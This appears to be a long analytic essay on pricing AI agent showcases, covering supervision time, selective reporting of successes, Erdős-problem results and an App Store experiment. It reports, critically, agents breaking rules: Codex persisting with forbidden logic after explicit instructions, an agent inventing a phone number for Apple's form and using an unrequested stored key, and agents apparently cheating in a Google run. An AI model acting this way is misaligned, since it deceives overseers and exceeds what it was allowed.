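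Both agents started from the same prompt and failed to train such a network. Codex then passed the tests by putting ordinary program logic inside the network's calculations, which the prompt forbade. Claude Code set the network's weights by hand, which the prompt allowed, but its first version also used operations that do not belong in a transformer. It rebuilt the network properly after Papailiopoulos asked whether this was a real transformer. Even the supposedly unaided round therefore included a human challenge, and the resulting computer was built by hand rather than trained.

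Papailiopoulos then started to help, though unevenly. He sent Codex about 26 messages over two sessions, most of them like "try a bigger model" or "don't quit". Codex worked for about 36 hours, produced 27 versions of the network and never reached 99%. It also kept using the forbidden logic despite explicit instructions to stop.

Papailiopoulos sent Claude Code 22 messages, catching it breaking the rules in some and suggesting in one that it split large numbers into bytes. That change cut the number of different symbols the network had to handle from about 65,000 to 256, and Papailiopoulos calls it arguably the most important reason the training worked. The resulting network got all of roughly 3,700 unseen single steps right, and more than 99.5% of about 800 runs of unseen programs.

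Measured by the number of messages, Codex had more help than Claude Code, but Codex failed and Claude Code succeeded. Papailiopoulos would reject this comparison when reviewing a paper, because the agents were solving different problems. Codex was working with numbers up to about 8 million, and Claude Code with numbers up to 127. Each agent also made only one attempt. Papailiopoulos suspects that Codex would have succeeded with the advice Claude Code received, but has not tried it.

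*The Agent's First Day* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same agent on the same hard workplace tasks with and without human hints about strategy. The hints raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.83, while repeated rounds of learning from the agent's own experience added only 0.04. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the size of the gap is mostly of historical interest.

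Good advice is hard to price by the hour. If each message to Claude Code took three minutes, all 22 took 66 minutes, or $330 at $300 an hour, and the suggestion about bytes cost $15. But that suggestion came from someone who had helped design a hand-built version of the same computer in 2023. A company without such a person can't hire one for three minutes when the agent gets stuck. A useful record of supervision therefore includes what the supervisor knew as well as the time spent.

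### Six days and three interventions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept human help to a minimum and recorded the help they did give. They took the central research questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in the scaffold OpenClaw worked on each question, with six days, $3,000 of model usage, further credit for graphics processors and full internet access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The team calls this method a shadow evaluation.

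The team intervened three times. One intervention was a repair, a patch for an OpenClaw bug that crashed the agents' sessions. Another was permission to work 24 hours past the original deadline, and these hours are included in the six days. The third was a direction to rewrite the papers because the first versions were so hard to read, and it concerned their presentation but not the research. A count of interventions can mean little, because the patch restarted one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, saving the team 19 more interventions.

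The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. When asked beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered expected errors that the agents could not resolve.

The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When early ideas failed on small or artificial data, the agents narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

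The agents mainly lacked direction, since a supervisor would normally have told them to change course. A larger budget would probably not have helped, because they used only about $1,000 and $1,200 of their $3,000 budgets. Reading the papers was also expensive. If each expert spent two eight-hour days on the review at $100 an hour, each expert's time cost $1,600, more than either agent's tokens.

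Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to other approaches. The organisers disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The agents had six days, far less than the months the human authors took, although each agent had only one question from the paper to answer. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold failed in much the same way, after spending its $3,000 in just over two days. Stronger models have appeared since.

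The shadow evaluations also didn't include a version where an expert gave advice during the run, so we can't tell from them whether the papers needed one good suggestion, as Papailiopoulos's project perhaps did, or weeks of close supervision.

### Why supervision time needs a log

People who work with AI can be badly wrong about how much time it saves them. The best-known evidence, now mainly of historical interest, is a METR study from early 2025. METR asked 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

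On those averages, a developer who spent 119 minutes on a task with AI would have thought it would take 149 minutes without AI, when it would actually have taken 100. This kind of error affects any showcase whose makers estimate from memory how long the work would have taken by hand, as Lopopolo did for OpenAI's internal product.

METR's trial did not test whether people remember how long they spent supervising an agent, but it offers indirect evidence that suggests caution. METR also recorded the developers' screens and labelled a sample of the recordings in steps of about ten seconds. When analysing how developers spent their time, it excluded recordings whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. METR evidently did not consider self-reported times reliable enough to use unchecked.

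The slowdown estimate is out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the original trial, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

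The real savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those in the trial said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence for how much.

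In the new trial, developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The same problem applies to showcases. Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day supervising agents on three projects. The recorded total would be 24 hours if each project counted the whole day, but it might be only one hour if each team counted just the moments it remembered the engineer stepping in. Dividing the eight hours correctly among the projects requires a record made during the day.

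Scaffolds can already store the time of every message a person sends, which provides part of such a record but omits the hours spent reading and thinking between messages. To capture that time, a supervisor can note when each period of attention started and ended, which project it was for, and which of the four kinds of help it produced.

Surveys are a poor substitute for direct measurement. In spring 2026 METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work, and the median answer was that they worked three times as fast. The same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because AI had led them to take on extra tasks of little importance. METR examined the seven respondents with the most extreme answers and was confident that the two whose published work it could see had both overstated the gain in value.

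### When people secretly do the work

In the extreme case, people do the work instead of the AI and the company hides it. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced fraud charges against Albert Saniger, founder and former chief executive of Nate, a shopping app that offered to complete purchases on any retail website with one tap. Saniger allegedly told investors that AI did this without human intervention, except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. They also say that Saniger restricted access to the internal figures and told employees to keep them secret. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*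 (2025).

Leaving supervision hours out of a research demonstration differs from the conduct alleged in the Nate case, which involved false statements, made to obtain money, about whether the technology worked at all. Carlini doesn't count the hours spent on the compiler, but openly describes writing tests and a script that got the agents past their worst obstacle. Readers can see that people helped and can roughly estimate the cost. An incomplete account would be closer to the Nate case if the demonstration's makers denied help they had given.

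The two cases also differ in how costs grow. If a contractor earns $5 an hour and spends six minutes on each purchase, labour costs 50 cents per purchase, or $500,000 for a million, and cheaper tokens don't reduce that amount. Carlini's script, by contrast, took a limited amount of work and then served all 16 agents for as long as they ran. Anyone who suspects hidden labour could usefully ask whether human hours rise in step with output.

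### Does supervision shrink or move?

Some kinds of help seem to be disappearing. The agents in the shadow evaluations made nearly all their own repairs, which surprised most people who had made predictions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This is consistent with less supervision per unit of work, but also with a continuing need for expert direction.

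People now give some of their direction before the run starts. In its guidance on long-running agents, Anthropic advises users to spend most of their time writing the instructions. In a full account, those hours count as scaffold engineering. A project can therefore report fewer interventions than its predecessor even though people worked on it for just as long.

Other supervision has moved to the review of finished work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than those gains. Review hours belong under V, so H can fall while the total cost of human time rises.

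A fall in H can also mean that people have stopped paying attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervisors who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes. Their position paper draws heavily on older studies of automation and does not measure supervisors in showcases. Faster approvals do, however, lower the recorded cost of supervision. If an agent makes 200 requests in a day and its supervisor is paid $100 an hour, supervision costs about $28 at five seconds per request and about $667 at two minutes. A project that reports the $28 looks efficient, although the supervisor may have checked almost nothing.

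Supervision per result can fall even while supervisors stay just as busy. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour supervising each task and handled eight tasks a week. With a better model, each task needs 15 minutes, and the engineer takes on 32. The engineer still supervises for eight hours a week, but at $100 an hour, the marginal cost of supervision has fallen from $100 to $25 per task. Researchers could see this drop in a log kept for each task, but not in a survey of how engineers spend their time.

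## How selecting successes distorts the record

People mostly publish the projects that succeed, so a project's accounts can include every run and every hour of human work and still mislead readers about the resources such work usually takes. Selection means showing some runs, tasks or projects and not others because of how they turned out. If agents fail several times at a task before succeeding, the makers can report the failed runs too. But when a whole project fails and its team moves on, nobody publishes the resources it used, and even a thorough audit of the published projects would not find them.

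Suppose 20 teams each spend $50,000 on having agents build a database. Two succeed and publish honest accounts, and the other 18 publish nothing. Readers see a cost of $50,000 per success, but the 20 teams together spent $1 million on two successes, or $500,000 per success.

The gap widens if the cheapest successes get the most publicity. Suppose the teams still spend $1 million in total, but the two successes cost $20,000 and $80,000. A low figure makes a better headline, so most people hear about the $20,000 project, which cost a twenty-fifth of the $500,000 the teams spent per success. Publicity can also favor expensive projects, because a huge bill is news too, as Steinberger's $1.3 million was.

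Some teams also succeed and say nothing, perhaps because the work is routine or they don't want to help competitors. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, write that many researchers already use AI models "mostly quietly". If five of the 18 silent teams had succeeded, the field's cost per success would be about $143,000. Nobody can work out the right figure from the two published accounts alone.

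### What one success can show

A published success shows that it is possible for agents to do the task, however many failures go unreported, as long as the test of success is sound. A compiler that builds Linux still does so even if a thousand other teams failed to make one. But if a thousand teams all fail and the test wrongly passes 1% of them, ten teams will have a false success to announce.

One success is weak evidence of how often agents succeed, or at what average cost. If a database is worth $200,000 to a firm and an attempt costs $50,000, trying makes sense only if at least one attempt in four succeeds. Two published successes could come from two attempts or two thousand. Trends are also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If the success rate stays at 2% while attempts rise from 50 a year to 5,000, published successes rise from one to 100 even though the agents have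 not improved.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that average performance is the wrong thing to look for in a showcase. They concede that each experiment has a sample size of one, but they want to know the best that agents can do with enough money and help, because what is possible today under favourable conditions may soon be common. When their agent got an app into the App Store, that single success led them to warn Apple about automated spam a month before publishing.

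I think this reply works for the warning but not for the size of the threat.

Building and submitting the app cost about $25. If Apple approved nine in ten such apps, a spammer would pay about $28 for each one published. If it approved one in 20, the cost would be $500. A success proves that agents can do at least that much, and another team may soon do better.

### Problems that were open only on the list

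Mathematics is a good field for studying selection because many of its open problems are on public lists. The best known list is a website where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to Futurism's *Do the Math*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems site, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found existing solutions. Weil deleted the post. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke accurately describe the work as finding published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. Finding published solutions is useful, but its cost is a poor guide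 to the cost of a new proof.

It is easy to repeat the mistake of treating a solved problem as open. On Christmas morning, Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto posted an AI-generated proof of Erdős Problem 333. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a solution in 1977.

When an agent tries every problem on a list of "open" problems, its successes tend to include a disproportionate share of those that were already solved. Suppose that 35 of 700 listed problems have published solutions, and that the agent finds ten of these solutions and solves 1% of the other 665 problems, or about seven. More than half of its 17 successes then come from the 5% of problems that were mislabeled.

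### How 700 problems became four results

Google DeepMind encountered this in a study that reports on every problem it tried. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave an agent called Aletheia all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in early December 2025. The agent checked its own answers first. Mathematicians then read those that passed, and specialists examined the most promising.

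| Stage | Number left | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the agent | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed the agent's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Left after a first human reading | 27 | 3.9% |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, in full or in part | 4 | 0.6% |

Of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Searching the literature took longer than any other step. The count of new results fell from nine to four as outside experts recognised old solutions. The team's experts think none of the remaining four would make a research paper on its own.

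If DeepMind had announced only the four, readers could not have known about the other 696. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that even the full figure of 13 in 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and the 700 include problems that were never really open.

A second DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, so their logic was not in doubt. Two of the problems had been open since 1970, according to Aarhus University, where one of the team works. But if each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the search cost about $106,000, or $11,800 per success. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also find that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, of which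 the agent had unambiguously resolved four. Counting only those four raises the cost to about $26,500 per success.

### A list fixed in advance

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom wanted to avoid what they call "a numerator without a denominator". Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models then had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 per attempt, and had to produce a proof in Lean to succeed. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, at an expected cost of about $10,000 per resolution. The other four models resolved none.

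The pair then paid for more attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, which brought the number of conjectures resolved to five. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or $44,000 per resolved conjecture. If they had announced only the cheapest successful run for each of the five, the average would have been $317, about 140 times less. Selection can lower the reported cost even for a single problem. Astra resolved Problem 74 in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and someone looking for a headline would naturally report the $47 run.

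These results describe one model in one scaffold. Requiring the proof to be in Lean may also have hidden some correct arguments, because an agent sometimes has to rebuild standard results that Lean's library lacks.

### OpenAI's missing denominator

OpenAI's announcements in the second half of 2026 show what readers could infer with and without the number of problems tried. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems, which the company said cost under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, noted that there was no news of how many problems had $2,000 spent on them without being solved. If OpenAI had tried 100 problems at $2,000 each, the ten results would have cost $20,000 each, and if it had tried 1,000, they would have cost $200,000 each.

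On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company published the results on 6 October, as 722 papers in 372 groups, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems.

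That extra number lets readers roughly estimate the success rate and the cost per solution. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 results, or about 234, as full solutions. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems and made publishable progress on about 9%. Leech and colleagues estimate that computing cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failure cost as much as each success, the total was $400,000 to $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. At least one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost much more.

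Solving 6% of thousands of open research problems is extraordinary, and reporting the total number of problems makes the achievement easier to believe. The rate still depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement implied a rate of 45%, and a different choice of problems could explain much of that gap.

Outsiders can remove this freedom by setting the problems themselves. In First Proof, mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the company's attempts at all ten problems in the first batch. For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars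 per problem. That count combines the successes of all four systems, so a buyer who uses only one should probably expect fewer.

### The most-studied problems since May 2026

In early 2026 a sceptic could reasonably say that AI was solving problems nobody had bothered with. Feng and colleagues said much the same about their own results. Binder has since tested that idea by ranking open problems according to how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them, then counting how many were solved in the six months from May 2026, either by AI alone or by people with heavy AI assistance.

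| Rank | Problems | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Share resolved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 70 | 39 | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 200 | 123 | 63 | 32% |

Mathematicians had previously resolved about 1% of such problems a year, so the expected number resolved from the top 100 in six months was about 0.5. The actual number was 32, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

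Selective reporting cannot explain this, because the list has a fixed length. If 32 of 100 problems have been resolved, companies can be hiding at most 68 failures, so the share resolved is at least 32%. A showcase without a fixed list provides no such minimum. Binder compiled the ranking afterward, so hindsight may have influenced it somewhat, but AI companies had little influence over how often mathematicians had mentioned a problem in earlier decades. The successes also did not cluster among the less-studied problems, as one would expect if AI could solve only neglected ones.

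The list sets no limit on what a success may cost. Laboratories may have made thousands of failed attempts at the other 68 problems, or at the 32 before solving them, without changing the count. This also helps explain how 32% is compatible with Astra's 3% on Bloom's list. Binder counts a problem as resolved if anyone resolved it with any model at any expense, whereas Astra had one attempt and $300.

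The record also supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that showcases can serve as early warnings. DeepMind's four minor results in January were rare and easy, but anyone who dismissed them for that reason badly misjudged the rest of the year. However, a warning that came true is also a selected case. Measuring how reliable showcases are as warnings would require listing them as they appear and checking years later which ones led to widespread use.

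### What the remedies cost the publisher

Publishing a list of tasks before starting them costs almost no money and is the most effective measure against selection across projects, because teams can no longer hide their failures. However, a team that does this risks failing in public and shows competitors what it is working on. A competitor with more computing power might then start on the same problem and finish first. A team could instead leave a dated list with an independent body, which would publish it when the project ended. The body would have to publish every list it received, because otherwise teams could keep the embarrassing ones sealed.

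Reporting the number of attempts and the total bill takes little work, because the provider's records already contain both. Grading every attempt is expensive. If a mathematician who costs $100 an hour needs two hours per answer, grading the 212 answers that passed Aletheia's own check costs $42,400, and grading all 700 costs $140,000. Lean removes most of that expense, but someone has to supply the formal statements. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 from an existing library and had to produce and review the other 18. Full reporting also weakens a company's publicity, because "372 results" sounds better than "9% of the problems we tried".

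Publishing a failed project takes staff time and may save competitors from repeating the mistake. In the example with 20 teams, if each of the 18 failed teams spent four hours on a short notice, at $100 an hour, the total cost would be $7,200, less than 1% of what the field spent. But each team would pay for its own notice while others benefited, which is probably why so few teams publish one. Failures often went unpublished before AI agents too, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a 2012 finding that positive results make up more than 85% of the scientific literature. Some failures do get published, such as the two rejected papers from the shadow evaluations. A notice of failure should give the model and the date, because a newer model may succeed within months.

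Logs can expose passwords, private data and valuable methods, so someone has to read and edit them before release. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Code had been released for 83% of them, but the execution records or random seeds needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of its 372 results, with compressed summaries of the model's attempts.

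A team can avoid the editing by releasing everything, but then readers bear the cost of reviewing it. Gusev and Bernal Neira published their agents' whole unedited output and estimate that a full review would take them months. At $100 an hour, three months of one person's time is about $50,000. Complete logs include the failed runs and human help within a project, but they omit the projects a team chose not to publish, so they are most useful alongside a list of everything the team tried.

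## A complete account worked through and compared with human costs

The App Store experiment is one of the few projects with enough published detail to fill in most of the formula. It was the first project of CRUX, a group of 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry who test agents on long tasks in real settings. Kapoor and colleagues reported the computing cost, set-up time and human help, and released the agent's logs.

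### The App Store experiment from start to finish

CRUX focused more on whether the agent could meet Apple's requirements than on whether it could program a breathing app. A developer has to sign the app with digital certificates, publish a privacy policy, prepare screenshots, fill in compliance forms and satisfy Apple's reviewers. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the OpenClaw scaffold, controlled a virtual Mac and had accounts for email, GitHub and Apple's developer programme.

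The eight hours of human set-up consisted of giving the agent control of the Mac, setting up the logs and opening the accounts. Two dry runs, which did not use Apple's submission system, exposed bugs in the scaffold. In the final run, the agent built the app, published the privacy policy and submitted everything for review in 45 minutes.

During the ten-day wait for Apple's approval, the scaffold woke the agent every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of every 30. At first this cost $35 an hour, slightly more than the $33 an hour for building the app ($25 for 45 minutes). Partway through, without any instruction, the agent started using subagents that did not need the whole history and kept shorter daily notes. The cost fell to $3 an hour.

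Those two rates allow a check on the $1,000 total, of which about $975 went on waiting. If the agent spent x of the 240 hours at the higher rate, then:

35x + 3 × (240 − x) = 975

This gives x = 8, so the agent probably found the cheaper method on the first day. At $35 an hour throughout, the wait would have cost $8,400.

Four of the five human interventions had little to do with the agent's ability. Apple stops software from approving some security prompts, so a person had to approve those and log in to the developer account. Someone restarted OpenClaw after a crash, and the team told the agent to ask for approval before publishing, as Apple's policies require. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent could not find credentials it already had. A team member suggested reusing them, but the agent instead found a stored key that still worked.

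The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team found out about the fake number only later, although it checked on the agent once a day.

### The account, line by line

The table prices human time at $100 an hour. It assumes ten minutes for each daily check and each intervention, and two hours for testing the app and fixing its two known defects (a sound switch that does nothing and a badly formatted screenshot). It also assumes that each dry run cost as much as the final build.

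| Item | Quantity | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and submitting the app (R) | 45 minutes | $25 | Reported |
| Checking the review status (R) | 10 days | $975 | Reported total minus $25 |
| Dry runs (R) | 2 | $50 | Estimated |
| Tokens for the set-up (S) | | $50 | Reported |
| Work on the set-up (S) | 8 hours | $800 | Hours reported, wage assumed |
| Daily checks (H) | 10 | $167 | Estimated |
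| Interventions (H) | 5 | $83 | Number reported, time estimated |
| Testing and repair (V) | 2 hours | $200 | Estimated |
| Mac and developer account | | | Unknown |
| Analysis of the logs | | | Unknown |
| **Total of the priced lines** | | **$2,350** | |

The reported items come to $1,850 and the guesses to $500, so doubling every guess would raise the total by only about a fifth. The total depends more on the wage. At $300 an hour, the 12.5 hours of human work in the table would cost $3,750 and bring the total to $4,850.

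The unknown items are harder to dismiss. Researchers who want to know what the agent did have to analyse the logs, though a company that only wants an app would not. Kapoor and colleagues note that the logs of long tasks can contain hundreds of millions of tokens. At $5 per million tokens, having a model read 200 million tokens once would cost $1,000, as much as the whole run.

### The first app and the thousandth

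A company that already has the scaffold can skip the set-up and the dry runs. It can also wake the agent once an hour instead of every five minutes. Checks every five minutes cost $3 an hour, or about 25 cents each, so 240 hourly checks over ten days would cost about $60. They might cost more if the agent's history drops out of the provider's cache between checks. A person would still need perhaps ten minutes for the logins and the approval.

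| | First app | Thousandth app, tested | Thousandth app, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and submitting | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Checking the review status | $975 | $60 | $60 |
| Set-up and dry runs | $900 | $0 | $0 |
| Supervision | $250 | $17 | $17 |
| Testing and repair | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$2,350** | **$302** | **$102** |

The $900 for set-up and dry runs adds only 90 cents per app when spread over a thousand apps, which leaves testing as the largest cost. A publisher can skip testing if an app counts as a success once Apple publishes it, but not if every switch has to work. CRUX's app would have failed that stricter standard until somebody repaired it.

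These totals hold only if Apple approves every app and one developer account is enough for all of them. The experiment provides little evidence on either point. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so nobody learned how the agent would have handled a rejection.

### A reporting standard

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what they are measuring, log human interventions, do dry runs, measure the cost, and analyse and release the logs. Together with the cost formula, these recommendations form a short standard for any showcase.

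| What to report | What to conclude if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The goal and the test of success | There is no n, so there is no cost per accepted result |
| Every run, including dry runs and failures, with the model, token counts and date of the prices | The bill is a minimum |
| Hours spent on prompts, tests and other set-up, and any inherited material | Somebody starting from nothing would pay more, by an unknown amount |
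| Each intervention, and the hours people spent watching | The agent may have needed help, so the run does not establish autonomy |
| Hours spent checking and repairing the output | The output is a draft whose finishing cost is unknown |
| The output and the logs | Outsiders cannot check the other lines |

In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92, using 2.6 billion tokens at about 35 cents per million. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), a critique by Rabanser and colleagues in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, credits Google for giving the exact cost and the token count but finds that most of the other items this standard requires are missing.

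The single prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long. If it had 3,000 lines and each took a minute to write and check, the prompt alone would cost $5,000 at $100 an hour, more than five times the $916.92 token bill. That bill doesn't appear to include an earlier run in which the agents appeared to cheat, after which Google added safeguards and ran the task again. Google said the final run needed no human guidance or corrections, but it did not define what would have counted as either, and it did not release the prompt, code or logs.

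Readers should not treat a missing item as zero, or as evidence that the makers are hiding something. They can instead work out how large the missing items would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose that a small team would need 400 hours to write a comparable operating system, at a cost of $40,000. The missing items would have to exceed $39,000, or about 390 hours of work, for the agents to cost more. That seems unlikely for one prompt and some supervision, so the claim that the agents were cheaper would probably still hold.

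A claim that the agents wrote the system from scratch is less well supported. Google pointed out that simple operating systems are common student projects with public code, but it did not report checking whether the agents had copied any. If they copied large parts, they should be compared with a programmer who was also free to copy, and who might need far fewer than 400 hours.

### Counting the same items for people

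Comparisons with human work often count every hidden cost of using agents and none of the hidden costs of human work. METR's review of software patches can show how much this matters. Maintainers would have accepted about 34% of the AI patches that passed the tests and 68% of the human ones, before METR's adjustment for how strict the maintainers were. Suppose an AI patch costs $3 in tokens, a programmer writes the same patch in 20 minutes ($33), and a maintainer takes 15 minutes to review either one ($25).

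AI patch: ($3 + $25) / 0.34 = $82 per accepted patch

Human patch: ($33 + $25) / 0.68 = $86 per accepted patch

The AI and the programmer cost about the same when reviews and rejections are counted for both. Comparing the AI's $82 with the programmer's $33 would make people seem far cheaper, and using $3 for the AI instead would suggest the opposite.

The list price of a token helps pay for the provider's staff, buildings and profit, so the comparable figure for an employee includes benefits, office space and a share of the manager's time. These can add a lot to the hourly wage. The $100 an hour used here is meant to include them, except that it leaves out the manager's time where that has its own line.

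People also report their work selectively. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's last theorem, but a full count of the effort would include the many other mathematicians who worked on it and failed. Counting only Wiles's time is the same mistake as pricing a security flaw by the $50 run that found it.

Even peer review, the human standard of success, can be unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A company could therefore generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and announce only one that was accepted by chance. This is one reason CRUX asked experts on each research question to grade its agents' papers instead of relying on ordinary peer review.

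A fair comparison also requires equal quality and scope. In that study, each agent used roughly $1,000 to $1,200 of tokens on a question from a paper that had taken people months. If three months of one researcher's time costs $48,000, the human work cost 40 times as much, but each agent tackled only part of it, and the experts rejected both agents' papers, so there is no cost per accepted result to compare. Carlini's remark that the compiler cost a fraction of what human work would have cost is likewise reasonable for a compiler of that quality, but not for a replacement for GCC.

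In late 2026, the person in the comparison would often use an agent too, so the next table compares three ways of making the breathing app. The human hours are invented. A person working alone takes 16 hours to build and submit the first app and eight hours for each later one. A person with an agent takes three hours and $25 in tokens for the first app, and two hours for each later one. Both spend an hour on accounts for the first app. Testing and repair take two hours per app in all three cases. The manager spends an hour on the first app and half an hour on each later one.

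| | Agent alone | Person alone | Person with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work (R) | $1,050 | $1,600 | $325 |
| Set-up (S) | $850 | $100 | $100 |
| Supervision (H) | $250 | $100 | $100 |
| Testing and repair (V) | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| **First app** | **$2,350** | **$2,000** | **$725** |
| **Each later app** | **$302** | **$1,050** | **$475** |

For a single app, the agent working alone is the most expensive option, because most of the set-up is there so that it can work without a person present. Its total cost falls below that of the person alone from the second app, and below that of the person with an agent from the eleventh. These results depend largely on how often the agent checked the review status. With hourly checks from the start, the first app would have cost $1,435, less than the person alone, and the agent's total cost would fall below that of the person with an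 agent from the sixth app.

The agent finished in 45 minutes what would have taken the hypothetical programmer two working days, but its speed matters less than one might expect because both would then have waited ten days for Apple.

### Binder's estimates for mathematics

Binder made a broader comparison in December 2026, using open problems in mathematics. As with Navier–Stokes, the costs come from estimates of the number of arithmetic operations each problem took.

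| | Problems with data | Lowest (operations) | Mean (operations) | Highest (operations) | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ | $110 |
| Formalizing a proof in Lean | 49 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²¹ | $940 |
| Solving Navier–Stokes | 1 | | 6.5 × 10²³ | | $2.7 million |

At the same price per operation, solving a problem costs about $7 to $330, and formalizing a proof costs about $10 to $8,200. Binder treats Navier–Stokes as an outlier and leaves it out of the mean. Including it would raise the mean cost of solving a problem from $110 to about $270,000. The $110 figure is therefore a reasonable summary of the other nine problems, but a budget based on it could be far too small if the list included another problem like Navier–Stokes.

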